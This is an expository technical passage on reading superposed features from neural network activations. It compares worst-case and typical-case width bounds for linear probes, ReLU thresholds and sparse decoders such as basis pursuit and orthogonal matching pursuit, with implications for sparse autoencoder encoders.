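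The formula guarantees more directions than dimensions only when the dimension is large enough. For a coherence of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, it guarantees about 2,200 directions in 4,000 dimensions, fewer than the 4,000 that could be exactly orthogonal, but about 7 billion in 10,000 dimensions. Careful arrangements do better than random ones at moderate sizes. According to *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021), Kainen and Kůrková showed that at least $e^{d\mu^2/2}$ directions with coherence $\mu$ exist, which is almost 500 million in 4,000 dimensions for $\mu = 0.1$. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits the same two mathematicians with discovering such exponentially large sets in 1993.

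### A guarantee for every active set

Near-orthogonality of pairs does not by itself make sums of many vectors readable, because small overlaps can add up. Suppose at most $k$ features are active, with intensities between −1 and 1, and there is no noise. The interference in the matched probe's reading of feature $i$ then has at most $k$ nonzero terms, each of the form $f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$, and none is larger than $\mu$, so

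$$|w_i \cdot h - f_i| \leq k\mu.$$

(If feature $i$ is itself active, only $k-1$ others can interfere, and the error is at most $(k-1)\mu$.) A coherence of $\varepsilon/k$ therefore keeps every reading within $\varepsilon$. Putting this value into the formula for random directions gives a sufficient width of

$$d = \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

which is of order $k^2 \log n$ for a fixed tolerance. The square comes from combining two facts. Twice as many active features require overlaps half as large, and because overlaps shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, halving them takes four times as many dimensions.

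Only the choice of directions is random. Once the directions are chosen, we can compute all their dot products, and if none exceeds $\varepsilon/k$, the readout works for every feature, every active set and every choice of intensities. With 100,000 features, this check covers about $4 \times 10^{81}$ possible active sets of 20.

The bound $k\mu$ is also attainable. In an equiangular tight frame, every overlap has size exactly $\mu$. Suppose $k$ features other than $i$ are active, each with intensity 1 or −1, whichever makes its contribution to the readout positive. The probe for feature $i$ then returns $k\mu$ although feature $i$ is absent.

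Shi and colleagues point out that if there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, the Welch bound keeps $\mu$ above $1/\sqrt{2d}$, so $k\mu \leq \varepsilon$ requires $d$ to be at least $k^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Better directions can remove the logarithm and some of the constant, but $d$ must still grow as $k^2$. This limit applies only to matched probes with a coherence guarantee, and other linear probes might do better.

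### Why other linear probes need nearly as many dimensions

To rule that out, Garg and colleagues work with the dot products between probes and representation vectors. Too many representation vectors in too few dimensions must overlap, but this proves nothing about the best probes, because probes can separate vectors that are almost parallel, as the four-neuron example showed.

Suppose some set of linear probes reads every feature to within $\varepsilon$ on every input with at most $k$ active features. Let $M$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $M_{ij} = b_i \cdot w_j$, the response of probe $i$ to feature $j$. Its rank is at most $d$, since it is the product of an $n \times d$ matrix and a $d \times n$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are at least $1 - \varepsilon$, because each probe must read its own feature to within $\varepsilon$ when no other feature is active.

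An off-diagonal entry is large if its size exceeds $\varepsilon/k$. No row can contain $2k$ large entries, because at least $k$ of them would have the same sign. Turning on $k$ features with same-sign entries at intensity 1 would then push the probe's reading more than $k \times \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$ away from zero, even though its own feature is off. The proof shows that if $d$ is too small, some row does contain $2k$ large entries.

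It starts with the rank. The identity matrix has rank $n$, and a matrix close to the identity must also have fairly high rank. For a symmetric matrix with ones on the diagonal and other entries no larger than $\eta$, the calculation behind the Welch bound gives a rank of at least $n/(1 + n\eta^2)$, or about $1/\eta^2$ when $n$ is large. A sharper theorem, which Alon published in 2003, gives a rank of order

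$$\frac{\log n}{\eta^2 \log(1/\eta)}$$

and does not need symmetry. Dividing each row of $M$ by its diagonal entry makes the theorem applicable without changing the rank. With $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon/k$, it follows that $M$ has a large entry if $d$ is too small.

One large off-diagonal entry is harmless, so we next show that there are many. If we keep only the rows and columns for any $r = n/(4k+1)$ of the features, the smaller matrix also has rank at most $d$ and a diagonal close to 1, so Alon's theorem applies to it too. Hence every group of $r$ features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds strongly to the other.

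Now draw a dot for each feature and a line between any two that form such a pair. Every group of $r$ dots contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, gives the smallest number of lines for which this is possible. It is at least

$$\frac{n^2}{2r} - \frac{n}{2} = 2kn.$$

Each line accounts for at least one large entry, so $M$ has at least $2kn$ of them in its $n$ rows, and some row has at least $2k$. This is the contradiction. Keeping track of how small $d$ had to be for Alon's theorem to produce a large entry in each group gives the lower bound, for fixed $\varepsilon$:

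$$d \geq C_\varepsilon\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

Here $C_\varepsilon$ is a positive number that depends only on the tolerance. The bound is smaller than the sufficient width $k^2 \log n$ by little more than a factor of $\log k$, so the required width grows almost quadratically in $k$ even with the best choice of probes.

The theorem applies only when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{5k^3/n}$. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because $n$ dimensions always suffice, however many features are active. With 100,000 features, 20 of them active, the tolerance must exceed 0.63, so the condition can exclude cases of practical interest.

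A second version of the theorem covers on/off features and asks for less. Each probe only needs a threshold that its reading exceeds exactly when its feature is on. The same lower bound holds, this time for $k < \sqrt n$. It follows that adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe does not change the growth rate either. A ReLU's output is positive exactly when its input is, so the combination still amounts to comparing a linear reading with a threshold. (Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of $h$ do escape, and need a width of only order $k\log(n/k)$.)

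### Interference with random signs

An error of $k\mu$ requires a conspiracy: every overlap must be as large as possible, and all must push the reading the same way. With random directions, overlaps are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel. Each has variance $1/d$, and for a given probe they are independent, so the interference from $k$ features with intensities between −1 and 1 has a variance of at most $k/d$. Its typical size is

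$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{k}{\sqrt d}.$$

For 20 active features in 2,000 dimensions, this is 0.1. If all 20 overlaps had the typical size and the same sign, they would add up to 0.45.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a theorem. Fix any set of at most $k$ active features, then draw all $n$ directions at random. The probability that the interference in one particular reading reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/(2k)}$. Adding up this probability over all $n$ probes shows that, without noise, every reading is within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

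$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a width of order $k \log n$ is enough. The probes are matched probes, with no threshold or other nonlinear step.

This is consistent with the lower bound because the two results choose the directions and the active set in opposite orders. Garg and colleagues fix the directions and then let an adversary pick the active set. In Vompa's theorem, the active set is fixed first, and the directions are then drawn independently of it. The theorem is still informative about a network whose directions stay the same across inputs. If each active set fails for at most 1 percent of draws, then on average over draws, at most 1 percent of active sets fail. At least 90 percent of draws must therefore give directions that work for at least 90 percent of active sets, though some sets still fail.

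The second factor of $k$ comes from covering every active set, because the logarithm in Vompa's formula is taken of the number of events that must not happen. One active set has $n$ readings to protect, which contributes $\ln n$. There are roughly $(n/k)^k$ active sets, so protecting all of them contributes about $k \ln (n/k)$, and the width again grows as $k^2$.

It is less clear whether real inputs count as typical. The theorem requires directions that are independent of which features occur together, but training may well produce directions that depend on this. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which often appear together and can have similar directions. Their interference then has the same sign on most inputs where both occur. This might help a decoder that uses their co-occurrence, but it would wrongly raise a matched probe's output for "December" on a text about Christmas in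 July. Vompa therefore calls the connection to language models speculative.

Noise uses up part of the same tolerance. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every neuron and is independent of the features, the total error variance of a matched probe is at most $k/d + \sigma^2$. Extra dimensions reduce only the first term. Vompa's proof sets aside a share $\alpha$ of the tolerance for noise, which multiplies the width needed to limit interference by $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, so setting aside half the tolerance quadruples the width. This somewhat overestimates the width needed, since interference and noise seldom reach their limits together.

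Vompa tested a normal approximation to the interference in noiseless simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, running 40,000 trials for each combination. The predicted failure rate got closer to the observed rate as failures became rarer, down to about 0.25 percent, the lowest rate the trials could measure reliably. These tests support the probability calculation, but they used random directions too, so they provide no evidence about the directions in trained networks.

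### On/off features with a bias and a ReLU

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study both kinds of guarantee in a single model. Their features are either 0 or 1, and the decoder is the one from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + c)$$

Each output is a matched probe's reading plus a constant $c_i$, called a bias, with negative results set to zero. The bias acts as a threshold, since output $i$ is positive when the reading exceeds $-c_i$. The method succeeds if the outputs for the active features are positive and all others are zero.

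In the random version, each feature is on independently with probability $p$, so the average number of active features is $k = pn$. The representation vectors are fixed in advance. For unit-length vectors, the bias in the theorem is

$$c_i = -\frac12 - p\sum_{j\neq i} w_i \cdot w_j.$$

The sum removes the average interference, and the remaining $-\frac12$ puts the cutoff halfway between off and on. The theorem is simplest for a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers all directions of the space evenly. The decoder then recovers the whole active set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

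$$k \leq d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\delta)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right).$$

If the coherence is well below $1/\log n$, the number of active features can therefore be of order $d/\log n$. Equivalently, a width of order $k \log n$ suffices. When $\mu$ is negligible, the condition becomes $d \geq 8k\ln(2n/\delta)$, which is exactly Vompa's width for a tolerance of 1/2. The agreement makes sense because a halfway cutoff gives the right answer when the error is below 1/2. A second part of the theorem guarantees that the doubled outputs are also within a chosen tolerance of the true values, but requires a stricter limit on $k$.

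The improvement from $k^2$ to $k$ comes from allowing rare failures, not from the ReLU. Vompa obtained the same growth without one, and Garg and colleagues showed that a ReLU doesn't help when every active set has to work.

For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask for the largest $k$ at which one choice of biases recovers every active set of up to $k$ features. They found an exact criterion. Let $P_i(k)$ be the sum of the $k$ largest positive overlaps between $w_i$ and the other vectors, and let $N_i(k-1)$ be the sum of the sizes of the $k-1$ strongest negative overlaps. For unit-length vectors, recovery is possible if and only if, for every feature,

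$$P_i(k) + N_i(k-1) < 1.$$

When feature $i$ is off, $P_i(k)$ is the highest reading that $k$ other features can produce. When it is on, up to $k-1$ others can lower its reading to $1 - N_i(k-1)$. A threshold can separate the two cases exactly when $P_i(k) < 1 - N_i(k-1)$. Checking this inequality only requires sorting each vector's overlaps with the others. The corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is hard to verify for a given matrix.

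If the vectors for 50 features in 25 dimensions form an equiangular tight frame, every overlap is $1/7$ or $-1/7$ by the Welch bound. The criterion requires a sum below 1. The sum is $3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7$ for three active features and $4/7 + 3/7 = 1$ for four, so the decoder can recover every active set of three features but not every set of four. The paper's illustration uses a frame of this size with six active features, and a cutoff of $6/7$ still picks out exactly those six because their overlaps happen to have favorable signs.

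All equiangular tight frames with $n > d+1$ behave like this. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the positive and negative overlaps are balanced enough that the worst combination occurs for at least one feature. The largest guaranteed $k$ is therefore the largest whole number with $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, or about $\frac12\sqrt d$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

Random vectors with independent normal entries do slightly worse. For $n \geq d \geq 100$ and with probability at least 90 percent, the largest guaranteed $k$ is at least about $\frac14\sqrt{d/\ln(40n^2)}$ and at most about $\frac32\sqrt{5d}$. In both results, $d$ is of order $k^2$, up to a factor of $\log n$. The frames avoid this factor without violating the lower bound of Garg and colleagues because they can hold at most $d^2$ vectors. When $k$ is near $\sqrt d$, this limit keeps $\log n$ within a constant multiple of $\log k$, so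 the two logarithms in the lower bound roughly cancel.

### A layer with 100,000 features

The constants matter as much as the growth rates at realistic sizes. Take $n = 100{,}000$ features, $k = 20$ active at once, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. The worst-case guarantee needs a coherence of $0.5/20 = 0.025$, and random directions achieve it in

$$d = \frac{2}{0.025^2}\big(2\ln 100{,}000 + \ln 100\big) \approx 88{,}400$$

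dimensions. For a typical active set, Vompa's formula gives

$$d = \frac{2 \times 20}{0.5^2}\,\ln\frac{200{,}000}{0.01} \approx 2{,}690.$$

An orthogonal encoding would use 100,000 dimensions, and every feature could be read exactly, however many were active. The worst-case guarantee reduces the number of dimensions by less than 12 percent, but readout is no longer exact and the features can't all be active at once. The reduction is larger when there are more features or fewer active ones. For a billion features, again with 20 active, the same formula gives about 147,000 dimensions. For 100,000 features with only five active, it gives about 5,500.

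Both widths are sufficient, but neither is known to be necessary. The worst-case width is larger than random directions need, because bounding the interference by $k\mu$ treats every overlap as if it were as large as the worst pair's. A tighter calculation applies the tail bound for sums of overlaps to every combination of a feature, a set of 20 others and a pattern of signs, then adds up the probabilities. The number of combinations is very large, but the sufficient width grows only with its logarithm and falls to about 34,900.

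| Result | Directions | Active sets covered | Readout | Width that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, from coherence | Random | Every set of 20 | Matched probes | 88,400 |
| Same setting, adding up over active sets | Random | Every set of 20 | Matched probes | 34,900 |
| Vompa | Random | One set, chosen before the directions | Matched probes | 2,690 |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, random sets | Tight frame at the Welch bound | Random sets averaging 20, with 99% probability | Matched probes, bias and ReLU | 4,100 |
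| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, worst case | Random | Every set of 20 | Matched probes, bias and ReLU | 181,000 |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, worst case | Equiangular tight frame | Every set of 20 | Matched probes, bias and ReLU | 1,650 |

The figure of 181,000 exceeds the number of features, so the theorem for random directions is not useful at this size, even though its growth rate is nearly the best possible. The figure of 1,650 is lower than the typical-case width, but it assumes that an equiangular tight frame of about this size exists. If one does, its equal overlaps protect against every active set in fewer dimensions than Vompa's theorem requires for one active set with random directions. The difference between 88,400 and 2,690 therefore reflects the methods of proof as well as the difficulty of the two tasks.

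For random directions, though, much of the gap is real. In a layer with 2,690 dimensions, when a typical feature is off and the only features on are the 20 whose directions have the largest positive overlaps with its own, its matched probe returns about 1.5. Such a set keeps the reading above 0.5 until the layer has about 23,000 dimensions. In the smaller layer, a random set of 20 would produce a reading of about 0.09.

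Readings within 0.5 of the true values can still have a very low $R^2$ if the features are rare, as in the example from the first section. If each feature is on in one input out of 5,000, the mean squared interference at 2,690 dimensions is about 37 times a feature's variance, so the matched probes have an $R^2$ of about −36. Shrinking the readings helps, but if the features are uncorrelated, the $d/n$ limit from the previous section keeps the average $R^2$ of any set of linear probes at or below 0.027. For on/off features, rounding each reading to 0 or 1, which is a nonlinear step, would still recover all 100,000 features on a typical input.

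## Thresholds and sparse decoders: reading what a linear probe reads poorly

Sparsity does not raise the maximum $R^2$ a linear probe can reach, but it allows for decoders that add a step, such as rounding, after the weighted sum.

### A budget of $R^2$

For $n$ uncorrelated features, the $R^2$ values of linear probes add up to at most $d$, so their average is at most $d/n$. This holds whether the features are rare or common, and even if their variances differ.

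To prove this, first shift and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. No best $R^2$ changes, because a probe can have a constant and any length. Now treat random quantities as vectors, with the average product $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ as their dot product. The features then have length 1 and, being uncorrelated, are at right angles to one another. The activations, with their means subtracted, span a space of $m \leq d$ dimensions, and the output of every linear probe lies in that space, apart from a constant. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. The best linear estimate of $f_i$ is its projection onto the space, and $R_i^2$ is the squared length of the projection:

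$$R_i^2 = \sum_{j=1}^m \mathbb{E}[f_i u_j]^2$$

Adding this up over the features and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n R_i^2 = \sum_{j=1}^m \left( \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[f_i u_j]^2 \right) \leq m \leq d.$$

The sum in brackets adds up the squared components of one vector of length 1 along $n$ perpendicular directions, so it cannot exceed 1.

The proof doesn't assume an additive mixture, so the same budget applies to a network that writes its features into the layer nonlinearly, as long as the readout is linear. The proof does require the features to be uncorrelated, because two features that always occur together can share a single dimension and both have an $R^2$ of 1.

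Sparsity does not appear in the proof because squared error depends only on averages of products. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that any linear readout has the same reconstruction error on two feature distributions with the same second moments. By this measure, a feature that is on in one input out of 5,000 is no easier for a linear probe to read than a feature with a bell-shaped distribution and the same mean and variance.

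In an additive mixture without noise, and with equal variances, each feature's share of the budget has a simple formula:

$$R_i^2 = w_i \cdot (W W^\top)^{-1} w_i$$

Statisticians call the right-hand side the leverage of $w_i$. In the example with anger at $(0.6, 0.8)$, question at $(1, 0)$ and sarcasm at $(0, 1)$, the leverages are 0.50, 0.82 and 0.68, which add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Anger has the smallest leverage because its direction lies between the other two.

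Random directions divide the budget almost equally. Borobia and colleagues compared them with 40 matrices of learned directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders. The standard deviation of the leverages was 9 to 47 percent of their mean in the learned matrices and at most 2 percent in random matrices of the same shapes. If the features behind the learned directions were uncorrelated and equally variable, linear probes would therefore read some of them much better than others.

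However, equal leverages don't prove that a code is good. Suppose the layer has $d$ orthogonal directions, each shared by several features. All the leverages are then equal, but no decoder can tell apart two on/off features with the same vector, as Borobia and colleagues point out.

### Matched probes have the wrong length

The minimum total error, in units of feature variance, is $n-d$ for the best linear probes and $n(n-d)/d$ for matched probes with unit-length vectors. With 100,000 features in 2,690 dimensions, the minimums are about 97,000 and 3.6 million. Guessing the mean for every feature would give a total error of 100,000.

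Most of this difference comes from the length of the probes. Suppose the representation vectors form a tight frame with equal total overlaps, and multiply every matched reading by a constant $c$. The average error per feature is then

$$(1-c)^2 + c^2\left(\frac{n}{d} - 1\right),$$

where the first term is lost signal and the second is interference. It is smallest at $c = d/n$, where it equals $1 - d/n$, the lowest error that any linear readout can average. In a tight frame the best linear probe is therefore the matched probe with its output turned down, here by a factor of 37. When a feature is on, the typical output is 0.027 instead of 1.

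That estimate is far from the feature's true value of 1, but it minimizes the squared error. Almost all readings are of absent features, and shrinking them towards zero reduces the total error by more than shrinking the few present ones increases it. Shrinking doesn't help identify which features are on, because multiplying every reading by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. A cutoff of 0.5 on the matched readings picks out exactly the same features as a cutoff of 0.0135 on the shrunken ones. The two sets of probes therefore carry the same information, even though the matched probes have an $R^2$ of about −35 and the shrunken ones have an $R^2$ of 0.027.

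### Poor $R^2$, good classification

With random directions again, and 20 of the 100,000 features on at intensity 1, the interference in a matched reading of an absent feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/2690}$, or about 0.086. A cutoff of 0.5 is therefore 5.8 standard deviations from zero. If the interference follows a normal distribution, the reading for a given absent feature exceeds the cutoff about three times in a billion. Even with nearly 100,000 absent features, only about one input in 3,000 produces a false alarm, and misses are even rarer.

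Linear probes have a low $R^2$ here because the standard deviation of the interference is about six times that of a feature that is on in one input out of 5,000. But when the feature is on, it moves the reading by 1, which is more than eleven standard deviations of interference. A threshold outputs zero for small readings and passes large ones at full strength. The thresholded outputs each have an $R^2$ of about 0.99998. The sum over all features is almost 100,000, compared with a linear budget of 2,690 for the layer.

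Classification scores, in turn, can overstate how well a probe reads features. If the same features share only 1,000 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.14. A cutoff of 0.5 still labels 99.98 percent of the features correctly, but so does a decoder that calls every feature absent, since only 20 in 100,000 are on. The cutoff produces about 20 false alarms per input, roughly one for each feature that is on, and the $R^2$ of its outputs is about zero.

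A higher cutoff repairs most of the damage. When a feature is on with probability $p$ and the interference is normal with variance $s^2$, the cutoff with the fewest errors is

$$\frac12 + s^2 \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The cutoff is above one half for rare features, because a moderately high reading is more likely to come from interference than from the feature itself. Here it is 0.67, and at that value the decoder makes about 0.1 false alarms and 0.2 misses per input, with an $R^2$ of nearly 0.99. A neuron can set such a cutoff with its bias, the constant it adds to its weighted sum.

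Features that vary in intensity are harder to detect with a threshold. In the layer with 2,690 dimensions, the largest false reading on a typical input is about 0.37. A twenty-first feature at intensity 0.3 would usually produce a lower reading than that, so no cutoff could pick it out. Vompa therefore requires the intensity of the weakest active feature to exceed the largest error on an absent feature plus the largest error on an active one. If intensities can be arbitrarily close to zero, no threshold is guaranteed to work, because a barely active feature produces almost the same activations as an absent one.

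### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of the gap between linear and nonlinear readout has one neuron and two features in opposite directions:

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

Shi and colleagues calculate this for independent on/off features, each on with probability $p$. The variance of $h$ is twice that of $f_1$, and the covariance of $h$ and $f_1$ equals the variance of $f_1$. The squared correlation is therefore 1/2, which is the highest $R^2$ a linear probe can reach for either feature, whatever $p$ is. The two $R^2$ values add up to the full budget of 1.

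A ReLU decoder reads $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is on, $h = 1$ and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, $h = -1$ and the outputs are 0 and 1. The decoder fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the layer looks empty. This happens with probability $p^2$, so each feature has

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

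At $p = 0.01$ it is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear probe for $f_1$, $h/2$ plus a constant, makes a large error whenever only one feature is on. These inputs become rarer as $p$ falls, but the variance of $f_1$ shrinks in proportion, so the ratio of error to variance stays at one half. The ReLU makes errors only when both features are on, and those inputs become rare much faster.

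The advantage ends at $p = 1/3$. Above that, both features are on together so often that the linear probe has the better $R^2$. The same value settles whether the neuron should hold two features at all. If it held only the first, a decoder could read that feature exactly and guess the mean of the other, for a total error of $p(1-p)$. Holding both with a ReLU readout costs $2p^2$, which is less when $p$ is below 1/3. (Shi and colleagues put the break-even point at 1/2, but their comparison guesses zero for the missing feature instead of its mean.)

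### Three directions in a plane

When the three color directions are 120 degrees apart, the overlap between any two is $-\tfrac12$. If only red is active, at intensity $t$, the matched readings for red, green and blue are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the last two to zero and leaves the first unchanged, so the result is exact at every intensity. Three features in two dimensions can therefore be read exactly, provided no two are active together.

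The ReLU misreads mixtures of two colors, but another decoder can recover them. When red is 1 and green is 0.5, the readings are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so the ReLU underestimates red and misses green. If none of the intensities is negative and at most two are nonzero, subtracting the smallest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 recovers them exactly. In this example, the subtraction gives 1.5, 0.75 and 0, and the multiplication gives 1, 0.5 and 0.

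Neither this decoder nor any other can recover three equal intensities. The three vectors add up to zero, so the activations are the same as for an input with no color. Shi and colleagues note that the error can be arbitrarily large, since the intensities can grow together without changing the activations.

In opposite pairs and triangles of features, all interference is negative, so a ReLU removes it without a bias. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ nonzero vectors can avoid having a positive dot product with one another, and placing an opposite pair on each of $d$ perpendicular axes reaches that limit. A layer that holds more than $2d$ features must therefore have some positive interference. The decoder needs a negative bias to suppress it, but that bias also shrinks the outputs for features that are present.

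### Searching for a sparse explanation

The decoder that handled mixtures of two colors used all three readings to work out which color was missing, instead of only applying a cutoff to each one. Compressed sensing extends this idea to large numbers of features.

When features outnumber dimensions, infinitely many lists of intensities produce the same activations $h$. A sparse decoder selects the list with the fewest active features. This is the true list if the true list has at most $k$ active features and every set of $2k$ representation vectors is linearly independent. If two different lists with at most $k$ active features each produced the same $h$, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and would produce zero activations, so the vectors involved would be linearly dependent.

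Random directions satisfy this condition as soon as $d \geq 2k$, so in principle 40 dimensions are enough for any 20 active features out of 100,000. But trying every possible set of 20 would take far too long, and with so few dimensions a tiny amount of noise could make a wrong set fit better than the right one. Practical decoders therefore use more dimensions and a faster method that doesn't try every set.

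**Basis pursuit** replaces the number of active features with the sum of the sizes of their intensities. Among all lists $f'$ that reproduce the activations, it chooses the one that minimizes

$$|f'_1| + |f'_2| + \dots + |f'_n| \quad\text{subject to}\quad W f' = h.$$

A computer can solve this efficiently as a linear program. The three colors show why the substitution tends to produce sparse answers. Adding the same amount to red, green and blue leaves $h$ unchanged, so every explanation of the mixture above has the form $(1+t,\ 0.5+t,\ t)$. If intensities cannot be negative, the smallest total is at $t = 0$, where blue is zero. Subtracting the smallest reading is basis pursuit with this restriction. Without it, red at 0.5 and blue at −0.5 would also fit the activations. That explanation is just as sparse and has a smaller total in absolute value, so basis pursuit would give the wrong answer.

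For large collections, the usual guarantee rests on the restricted isometry property. A matrix of representation vectors has it at order $s$, with constant $\delta_s$, if

$$(1-\delta_s)\,\|f\|^2 \leq \|Wf\|^2 \leq (1+\delta_s)\,\|f\|^2$$

for every list $f$ with at most $s$ nonzero intensities. In other words, the layer roughly preserves the length of every sparse list, and hence the distance between any two lists that are sparse enough. Vompa cites a 2008 theorem by Candès that basis pursuit recovers every list with at most $k$ active features exactly when $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1$, and that its error stays in proportion to the noise if there is some. Suitable random directions meet the condition with high probability once the width reaches a constant times

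$$k \log\frac{n}{k}.$$

This guarantee covers every active set and every choice of intensities, including those chosen to maximize interference. An adversary can cause a false positive in a matched probe by activating 20 features that each overlap slightly with an absent one. A sparse decoder avoids this error because it has to reconstruct the activations as a whole. The 20 active features already do so exactly, and under the restricted isometry condition, any reconstruction that uses the absent feature has a larger total intensity.

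*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. Nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096. These figures assume that the unknown constants in both formulas equal 1, so they show how differently the requirements grow, but not which features a real model of that width can hold.

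**Orthogonal matching pursuit** finds the active features one at a time. It computes all the matched readings, selects the feature with the largest reading, fits the intensities of all the features selected so far, and subtracts their contribution from the activations. It then repeats these steps on the remainder. In the mixture of red at 1 and green at 0.5, the first readings are 0.75, 0 and −0.75. If only positive readings count, the decoder selects red and subtracts 0.75 times its vector. The readings of the remainder are 0, 0.375 and −0.375, so the decoder selects green next, although green's first reading was 0. Fitting red and green together gives 1 and 0.5.

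A short argument shows when this works. Let $M$ be the size of the largest active intensity. The matched reading of that feature has size at least $M - (k-1)\mu M$, while an absent feature's reading is at most $k\mu M$. The first selection is therefore correct if

$$(2k-1)\mu < 1.$$

The residual after the fit is again a sum of active vectors and is orthogonal to all those already selected, so the same argument applies at each step and $k$ steps are enough. The bias-and-ReLU decoder of Ivanitskiy and colleagues recovers every active set in most equiangular tight frames under the same condition, but only for intensities of 0 and 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit also recovers a feature at intensity 0.01 next to another at 1, because it removes the strong one before looking for the weak one. Since the condition limits coherence, it again requires a width of order $k^2$. The condition is sufficient,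 but orthogonal matching pursuit can also succeed well beyond it.

**Iterative hard thresholding** revises all the intensities at once. Starting from zero, it repeats

$$f' \leftarrow \mathrm{top}_k\big(f' + \eta\, W^\top (h - W f')\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The first pass keeps the largest matched readings, as a simple threshold would. Later passes read only the part of the activations that the current estimate fails to explain, so interference from features already found largely disappears. A related method, LASSO, minimizes the squared mismatch between $h$ and $Wf'$ plus a penalty on the sum of the intensities' sizes, which suits noisy activations. Algorithms for it, such as ISTA and its faster version FISTA, follow the same loop but shrink every entry a little instead of keeping a fixed number.

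All these decoders need the representation vectors, whereas a researcher can fit a linear probe for one feature without knowing any of the others.

### Why a ReLU barely lowers the worst-case width

The worst-case lower bound of Garg and colleagues still applies when each probe gets a bias and a ReLU, even though a ReLU raised $R^2$ from 0.5 to nearly 1 in the one-neuron example.

The proof for on/off features adapts the one for linear probes. It rescales each probe to return 1 when only its own feature is on. The threshold between "off" and "on" must be below 1, or the probe would miss its own feature, and at least 0, or the probe would report its feature on an empty input. If the layer is too narrow, the argument from ranks and graphs shows that some probe responds to at least $2k$ other features, each with magnitude above $1/(k-1)$. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign. If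 they are positive, turning on those $k$ features pushes the reading above 1 and causes a false alarm. If they are negative, turning on $k-1$ of them along with the probe's own feature pushes the reading below 0 and causes a miss.

A bias and a ReLU can't repair this, since neither puts a lower reading above a higher one.

The one-neuron example also fails on some inputs. When both features are on, $h$ is 0, the same as when both are off, so no function of $h$ gives the right answer on both inputs. The example still has a high $R^2$ because both features are rarely on together, but the theorem requires the right answer on every allowed input. The triangle does better for on/off features, because a ReLU identifies any one or two active colors. The active ones read at least 0.5 and the absent ones at most 0. By the criterion of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the same holds for $d+1$ equally spaced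 vectors in $d$ dimensions with up to $d$ features on. This saves only one dimension compared with an orthogonal encoding, so it does not contradict a bound on how width grows.

A threshold therefore helps only if rare failures are allowed. In that case, it turns readings that only rank "on" above "off" into accurate values, which raises $R^2$. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation also returns accurate values, and it needs a width of only order $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, even when no failures are allowed.

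| Requirement | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with threshold | Sparse decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on every set of $k$ active features | About $k^2$, up to logarithms | About $k^2$, up to logarithms | $k \log(n/k)$ |
| Success on a typical set | $k \log n$ | $k \log n$ | $k \log(n/k)$ |
| $R^2$ near 1 for uncorrelated features | Nearly $n$ | $k \log n$, for on/off features | $k \log(n/k)$ |

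The widths leave out constants. Those that are upper limits assume that the directions are random or otherwise well spread. For the first two rows, success means reading every feature to within a fixed tolerance or, with a threshold, determining whether each feature is on.

Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer decoder could do. Each pass of iterative hard thresholding computes weighted sums and then applies a cutoff, so a network with several layers could in principle carry out a sparse search that one layer cannot. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can implement algorithms of this kind, though trained models may not do so.

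### Encoders of sparse autoencoders

A standard sparse autoencoder estimates all its features in one pass. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a bias, then it applies a ReLU or keeps the $k$ largest results. The worst-case theorem therefore applies to the ReLU version. If a model stored features so densely that only a sparse search could separate them, the ReLU encoder would confuse some combinations even if its decoder held the correct representation vectors.

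Vompa extends the conclusion to TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest readings. The theorem does not quite cover these, because the cutoff isn't fixed in advance but depends on the other readings for the same input. However, they still rank each feature by a single weighted sum, so an absent feature with enough interference can displace one that is present.

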